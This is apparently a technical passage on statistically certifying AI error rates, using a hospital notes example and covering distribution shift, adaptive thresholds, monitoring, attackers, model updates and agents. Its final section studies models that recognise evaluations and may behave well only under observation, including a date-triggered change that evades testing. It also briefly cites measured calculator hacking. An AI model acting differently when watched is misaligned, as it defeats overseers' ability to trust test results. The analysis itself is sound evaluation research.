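At a tolerance of 1%, the same model meets the requirement under the last rule and fails it under the others. The evaluator should therefore choose the rule before the test and state it in the certificate, along with who the raters were. Feng and colleagues warn that any bias in the human labels carries over into the certificate, and that statistical validity is not the same as moral correctness.

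## Checking that the tested inputs match use

Even if every label is correct, 299 answers without a failure support a guarantee only for the population the notes came from. The zero-failure rule assumes that test notes and future notes are independent draws from one distribution, and split conformal prediction assumes that they are exchangeable. Both assumptions fail if the hospital tests the system on notes from its own wards and then extends it to a maternity clinic.

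### Drawing the test from the domain of use

Nobody can list every possible clinical note with its probability, so Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, want developers to define the domain of use as a procedure for obtaining one random case. The description must be clear enough for engineers outside the project to understand it the same way. The hospital's description might be "number all the notes that wards submitted between April and June, and draw 299 numbers at random".

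Small changes in the sampling procedure change the population that the test represents. Suppose the hospital instead picks a random day and then a random note from that day. If there are 20 notes on a Sunday and 200 on a weekday, each Sunday note is ten times as likely as a weekday note to enter the test.

Nessler and colleagues also reject fixed test sets for certification, because information about the test cases can reach the training data or the engineers. They want a fresh random sample drawn after training ends. One of the three works for TÜV Austria, a certification company that would gain from mandatory testing, but their argument follows from the definition of a random sample.

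Few benchmarks come close to this standard. Among the benchmark articles reviewed in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 7.0% relied only on random sampling. Another 12.3% relied only on convenience sampling (taking whatever data was easy to get), and 27.0% used it for part of the benchmark. Even a random sample from a pool of exam questions supports a claim only about that pool.

A company that already has users can sample their requests. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI drew user messages uniformly from ChatGPT traffic, along with the conversation before each message. They excluded temporary chats, business customers, programmers' direct access to the model and conversations with attached files, so their estimates mainly describe the remaining traffic. Exclusions also limit what a certificate guarantees about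 overall use. If the hospital can't process handwritten notes for the test, and these make up 5% of use, a 1% certificate for the rest allows an overall violation rate of up to 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or almost 6%.

### How far the violation rate can rise

Let P be the distribution of the tested notes and Q the distribution of notes in use. The *total variation distance* d is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. "The system's answer is a violation" is one such event, so

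violation rate in use ≤ violation rate in the tested population + d.

Suppose 2% of traffic comes from the new clinic and the rest stays the same. Then d is at most 2%, and a system with a 1% certificate could have a violation rate as high as 0.98 × 1% + 2%, or about 3%, if it fails on every clinic note. If it fails on 10% of them, the limit is about 1.2%.

The distance must account for changes in the correct answers as well as in the notes. If a new guideline changes the correct dose of a drug that appears in 3% of notes, the notes look the same, but the violation rate can rise by three percentage points.

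The hospital can't measure d from a few hundred texts, since almost every note is unique, but it can find a lower limit by training a classifier to tell old notes from new ones. With equal numbers of each, no classifier can be right more than (1 + d)/2 of the time, so a true accuracy of 60% implies that d is at least 20%. Such a distance may be harmless, for instance if the hospital has only changed the header on its forms. If the classifier can't tell the notes apart, a better one still might.

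Another option is to allow for some shift before testing. Hanasusanto and colleagues study *ambiguous* chance constraints, which must hold for every distribution in a chosen set. They cite work by Hu and Hong on sets that contain all distributions close to a reference distribution, measured by likelihood ratios or by the KL divergence used in the PAC-Bayes bound. For those sets, the ambiguous constraint is equivalent to an ordinary one with a stricter tolerance. The table applies this to a 1% limit in use, with δ = 5%.

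| Assumed limit on the change | Highest rate allowed in the tested population | Clean test answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 1% | 299 |
| No kind of note becomes more than twice as common | 0.5% | 598 |
| Total variation distance at most 0.5% | 0.5% | 598 |
| KL(Q, P) at most 0.01 | 0.16% | About 1,880 |
| Total variation distance at most 2% | None | No number is enough |

The second row excludes new kinds of notes altogether, because something that never occurred before has become infinitely more common.

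### Adapting an old test to new traffic

If the hospital knows how the mix of notes has changed, it can reweight its old results. Suppose children's notes made up 5% of the tested population and now make up 20% of use. The likelihood ratio Q/P is 4 for a child's note and 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, for an adult's. Weighting each result by its ratio, as in importance sampling, gives an unbiased estimate of the new violation rate.

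To get a certificate, the hospital can use the ratios to thin the old sample, keeping every child's note and a random 21% of the adults' notes (0.84 divided by 4). The remaining notes are independent draws from the new mix, so the exact bound applies to them. Only a quarter of the sample remains, so the hospital needs about 1,200 old notes to end up with 299. Thinning makes sense if the old notes already have labels. Otherwise, it is cheaper to label 299 new notes.

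The hospital can find the ratios easily here by counting children. For a more general change in the text, it would have to estimate them, and errors in the estimates would make the guarantee inaccurate. Reweighting also assumes that the children's notes in the test resemble the new ones and that the right answers haven't changed.

Certifying each group separately avoids the need to know the new mix. Suppose the hospital divides its notes into five groups and gets 299 answers without a violation in each, or 1,495 in total. The violation rate is then at most 1% for any mix of the five groups. The hospital doesn't have to divide δ by five if it certifies the system only when all five groups pass. If some group has a rate above 1%, that group passes its test less than 5% of the time, so the system is wrongly certified less than 5% of the time. The division is necessary only if the hospital wants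 to use the system in the groups that pass when others fail. The guarantee doesn't cover a sixth group or a group whose own notes change.

### Updating the threshold after each label

*Adaptive conformal inference* (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, adjusts a threshold as labels arrive. For a system that answers when its confidence score is at least λ, a suitable update is

new λ = old λ + γ × (V − ε),

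where V is 1 if the system gave a wrong answer and 0 if it was right or abstained, and γ is the step size. With ε = 1% and γ = 0.01, a wrong answer raises the threshold by 0.0099, and every other outcome lowers it by 0.0001. Adding up the changes over T notes gives

average of V = ε + (final λ − first λ) / (γT).

If scores lie between 0 and 1, the system stops answering when λ passes 1, so λ cannot exceed 1 + γ. The average of V is therefore at most ε + (1 + γ)/(γT) for any notes in any order. After 10,000 notes, this limit is about 2%.

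This guarantee needs no assumption about the inputs, but it is weaker than a certificate in other ways. It covers an average over the past, so the errors may all have fallen in one week. It also limits wrong answers as a share of all notes, which is a weaker limit than a share of answered notes when the system abstains. It also requires someone to label every answer.

#### Kotte's transfer experiments

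In June 2026 Kotte tested what happens when an operator sets a threshold on one dataset and uses it on another. Kotte set thresholds for extracting names on newswire text and applied them to social media or Wikipedia, and set thresholds for question answering on trivia and applied them to Google queries. The test had 16 runs, with up to six models for each pair of datasets. The target was an average loss of at most 10% among answered inputs.

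A fixed threshold missed the target in 14 of the 16 runs. ACI also missed it in 14 runs at each of seven step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. In the runs that met the target, the models answered none or almost none of the inputs. Their base violation rates on the new data were between 40% and 84%, so the abstention floor was at least a third of the inputs.

The ACI results are weak evidence about ACI, because the update printed in the paper has the opposite sign. It lowers the threshold after an error, so the system answers more. The results suggest that the experiment also lowered the threshold after errors. At γ = 0.01, half of the runs left at most 10% of inputs unanswered, although the models in those runs were wrong on 45% to 75% of the inputs. One of these runs tested Qwen2.5-3B on 1,287 social-media inputs. Its average loss over all inputs was about 52%, whereas by the formula above, a threshold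 free to rise after errors would have kept it below 18%.

A corrected update would probably miss the target too. It would push wrong answers towards 10% of all inputs, which would require abstaining because the base rates are at least 40%. If it answered half of the inputs, about 20% of its answers would be wrong.

Kotte reports better results for gradual change. When the data were split in their original order, a fixed threshold missed the target in 15 of 25 configurations, while ACI missed it in one. But a threshold that moves the wrong way can also make the system abstain on nearly every input, so the number of misses is hard to interpret without the share of inputs answered.

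A third method, which Kotte calls a monitor, never missed the target in the 16 transfers, but it led the system to answer almost no inputs. The monitor receives a label for every input, including those the system didn't answer. For each candidate threshold, it maintains an anytime-valid upper bound on the average loss of all past inputs that scored above that threshold. It then uses the lowest threshold whose bound is within the target.

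The monitor did let the system answer when the target was achievable. On the record-filling task with a 10% target, a 14-billion-parameter model answered 388 of 600 inputs without an error. When Kotte relaxed the target to 40%, an 8-billion-parameter model answered 56% of inputs after they changed from newswire to social media, and it stayed within the limit.

#### What labels on unanswered inputs add

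Kotte attributes ACI's failure to having labels only for the inputs the system answers. Kotte proves that, under arbitrary shift, no rule with such labels can guarantee that the running error rate stays within the limit if it ever answers. In the proof, an adversary waits for the first input the system answers and makes that answer wrong, so the error rate is 100% at that point. The system can't prevent this because it must decide whether to answer before it sees the label.

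But the proof doesn't depend on labels being missing. The adversary can do the same to a system that sees every label, so full labels don't protect against arbitrary shift. The theorem behind Kotte's monitor is consistent with this, because it bounds only the average risk of past inputs above a threshold.

Labels on unanswered inputs also help show when a system can start answering again. Suppose a faulty scanner garbles digits for a week, and the system stops answering. If a pharmacist labels the unanswered notes, the hospital can see when the system's entries become reliable again. If the pharmacist labels only answered notes, the hospital has to let the system answer to find out. Either way, the hospital has to assume that next week will resemble the recent past.

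### Monitoring for a rise in violations

The hospital can also keep its threshold and monitor the violation rate with an anytime-valid test. A pharmacist checks a random sample of live answers, and the hospital keeps a running score of the evidence that the rate is above 1%. The score starts at 1. With q = 5% as the alternative rate, the hospital multiplies the score by 5 after each violation and by 0.95/0.99 after each clean answer. It stops the system when the score reaches 20. If the violation rate never exceeds 1%, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

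If the rate jumps to 5% at the start, the alarm takes about 90 checked answers on average. After a long good period it takes much longer, because the clean answers have reduced the wealth to almost nothing. The hospital can avoid this by restarting the test each month, but the chance of a false alarm then adds up over the year. Dividing δ by 12 keeps the yearly chance at or below δ, but the wealth then has to reach 240, which takes about 150 checks.

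Suppose the pharmacist checks 5% of the hospital's 10,000 monthly answers. The 150 checks then take about nine days. In that time, staff receive roughly 3,000 answers, about 150 of them wrong. Monitoring limits how long a failure lasts but can't prevent the first errors.

### When the inputs have no fixed distribution

#### Users who search for failures

A certified failure rate of at most 1% gives little protection against someone who is looking for failures. An attacker who draws 300 prompts at random from the tested population has up to a 95% chance of causing at least one failure. An attacker who learns from each reply will usually need fewer attempts.

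The certificate still applies to ordinary users. If attackers send at most 0.1% of the traffic and other users behave as before, the overall violation rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points.

To learn about attackers, the evaluator can treat a whole attack as one sample. For example, it could recruit 59 testers at random from a defined population and give each a day to break the system. If all 59 fail, the evaluator can certify at δ = 5% that a new tester from that population, with the same tools and time, would succeed with probability at most 5%. The result no longer applies once someone publishes a working attack, because others can copy it.

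#### Deployments that change their own inputs

Deploying a model can change its inputs. For example, doctors may write shorter notes once they know that software reads them. In *Performative Scenario Optimization*, Zhu and Han write the distribution of inputs as Pₓ, which depends on the decision x. Their method deploys a decision, samples the resulting inputs, solves the scenario problem for those inputs, and repeats with the new solution.

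At each round, the scenario theorem gives a bound ε on the new decision's violation rate, but only for the inputs that the old decision produced. To cover the inputs that the new decision will produce, Zhu and Han assume that moving the decision by a distance s changes the probability of a violation by at most L × s. The bound then becomes ε + L × s. With ε = 1% and L = 0.2, it is 3% for a move of 0.1 and 1.2% for a move of 0.01. If decisions affect the inputs weakly enough, the moves shrink from round to round and the bound approaches ε. But the operator has to know L, which depends on how people will react.

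A simulated filter for malicious prompts illustrates the method. Attackers reword their requests after each update to the filter. The filter stabilizes, but the formula for the attackers' rewording, as printed, makes malicious prompts easier to catch, so the simulation doesn't show that the method works against evasion.

The hospital can instead deploy the system on a small scale, wait until doctors' habits settle, and test it on a fresh sample. The certificate then covers the system with its current users as long as their habits stay the same.

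#### Updated models

A new version of the model needs its own test. The hospital can reuse the old notes if nobody used them to improve the new version, but people may send the new version different requests.

Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier GPT-5 model, had the next model write the following reply, and used these replies to predict how often the newer model would misbehave after release. For GPT-5.4 they tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across three releases, most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the rate in use. The worst prediction was for a behaviour called calculator hacking, which occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the predicted rate of 1.7.

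Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and the real environment, such as the state of the tools the model uses. With the environment held fixed, using the older conversations changed the rates by a factor of at most about 2.5. A hospital that trusted this factor could certify 0.4% on old notes to claim 1% for the new version, which takes 748 clean answers. But 2.5 was the largest factor in one release of one product, and the next release could exceed it.

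The simulation also did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. But it did better for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the cases where an old certificate is most misleading.

#### Agents whose steps depend on each other

An *agent* is a system in which the model takes a series of actions, such as finding a patient's record, checking for drug interactions and entering an order. If the model opens the wrong record, every later step may be wrong too. As with repeated answers to one question, 15 error-free runs of 20 steps each may provide no more information than 15 tests.

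The hospital can still certify whole runs. It draws tasks at random, starts each run from the same initial state, and records a 1 if any step breaks the requirement. If 299 runs are all clean, it can certify that at most 1% of runs contain a violation, however the steps within a run depend on each other. If the agent saves notes that later runs read, the runs are no longer independent, so the hospital has to clear the notes between runs, both in the test and in use.

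For a single long run, the theorem behind Kotte's monitor gives a weaker guarantee. It bounds the average risk per step so far, where each step's risk can depend on everything that came before. With Kotte's settings and δ = 5%, the margin after 1,000 graded steps is 4.8 percentage points. The bound doesn't cover the next step, which may be riskier than average, for example if the agent has just opened the wrong record.

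#### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently on prompts that look like a test, even if it can't identify tests with certainty. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that any feature more common in tests than in use is enough for this to happen. The cause could be overfitting to the style of benchmarks or a strategy of behaving well under observation, and the test results alone can't show which.

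Many models can tell evaluations from real use when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. The AUC, the measure used earlier for confidence scores, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest.

These scores also give a minimum distance between the evaluations and real use. If two distributions have total variation distance d, no classifier can tell them apart with an AUC above 1 − (1 − d)²/2. An AUC of 0.76 therefore requires a distance of at least 31%, and 0.89 requires at least 53%. Without a further assumption about how the model behaves, a certificate from such evaluations would guarantee almost nothing about performance in use. Part of the distance may come from which model wrote each transcript, since Li and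 colleagues found that this affected how test-like a transcript seemed.

Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 200 harmful requests to 35 open models, which complied with 18.0% of them on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real. The models evidently reacted to the wording, but the experiment doesn't show that recognising a test made them comply less. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which only five of 25 models had a gap in compliance above 1%.

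Developers often look for remarks such as "this seems to be a test" in a model's output. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often such remarks appear in safety evaluations and in real traffic, and finds similar rates except on jailbreak tests. A higher rate in the evaluations would be a warning, but the report acknowledges that a model may recognize a test without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activations of all six models studied.

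The hospital can avoid the problem by running the system on live notes without showing staff the entries, then drawing 299 of the entries at random for the pharmacist to grade. The selection can't affect the model's answers because it happens after them. The certificate is valid for the test period even if the model can recognise every benchmark. It doesn't cover cues that appear only later. For example, a model that changes its behaviour on 1 January could pass any such test in December.
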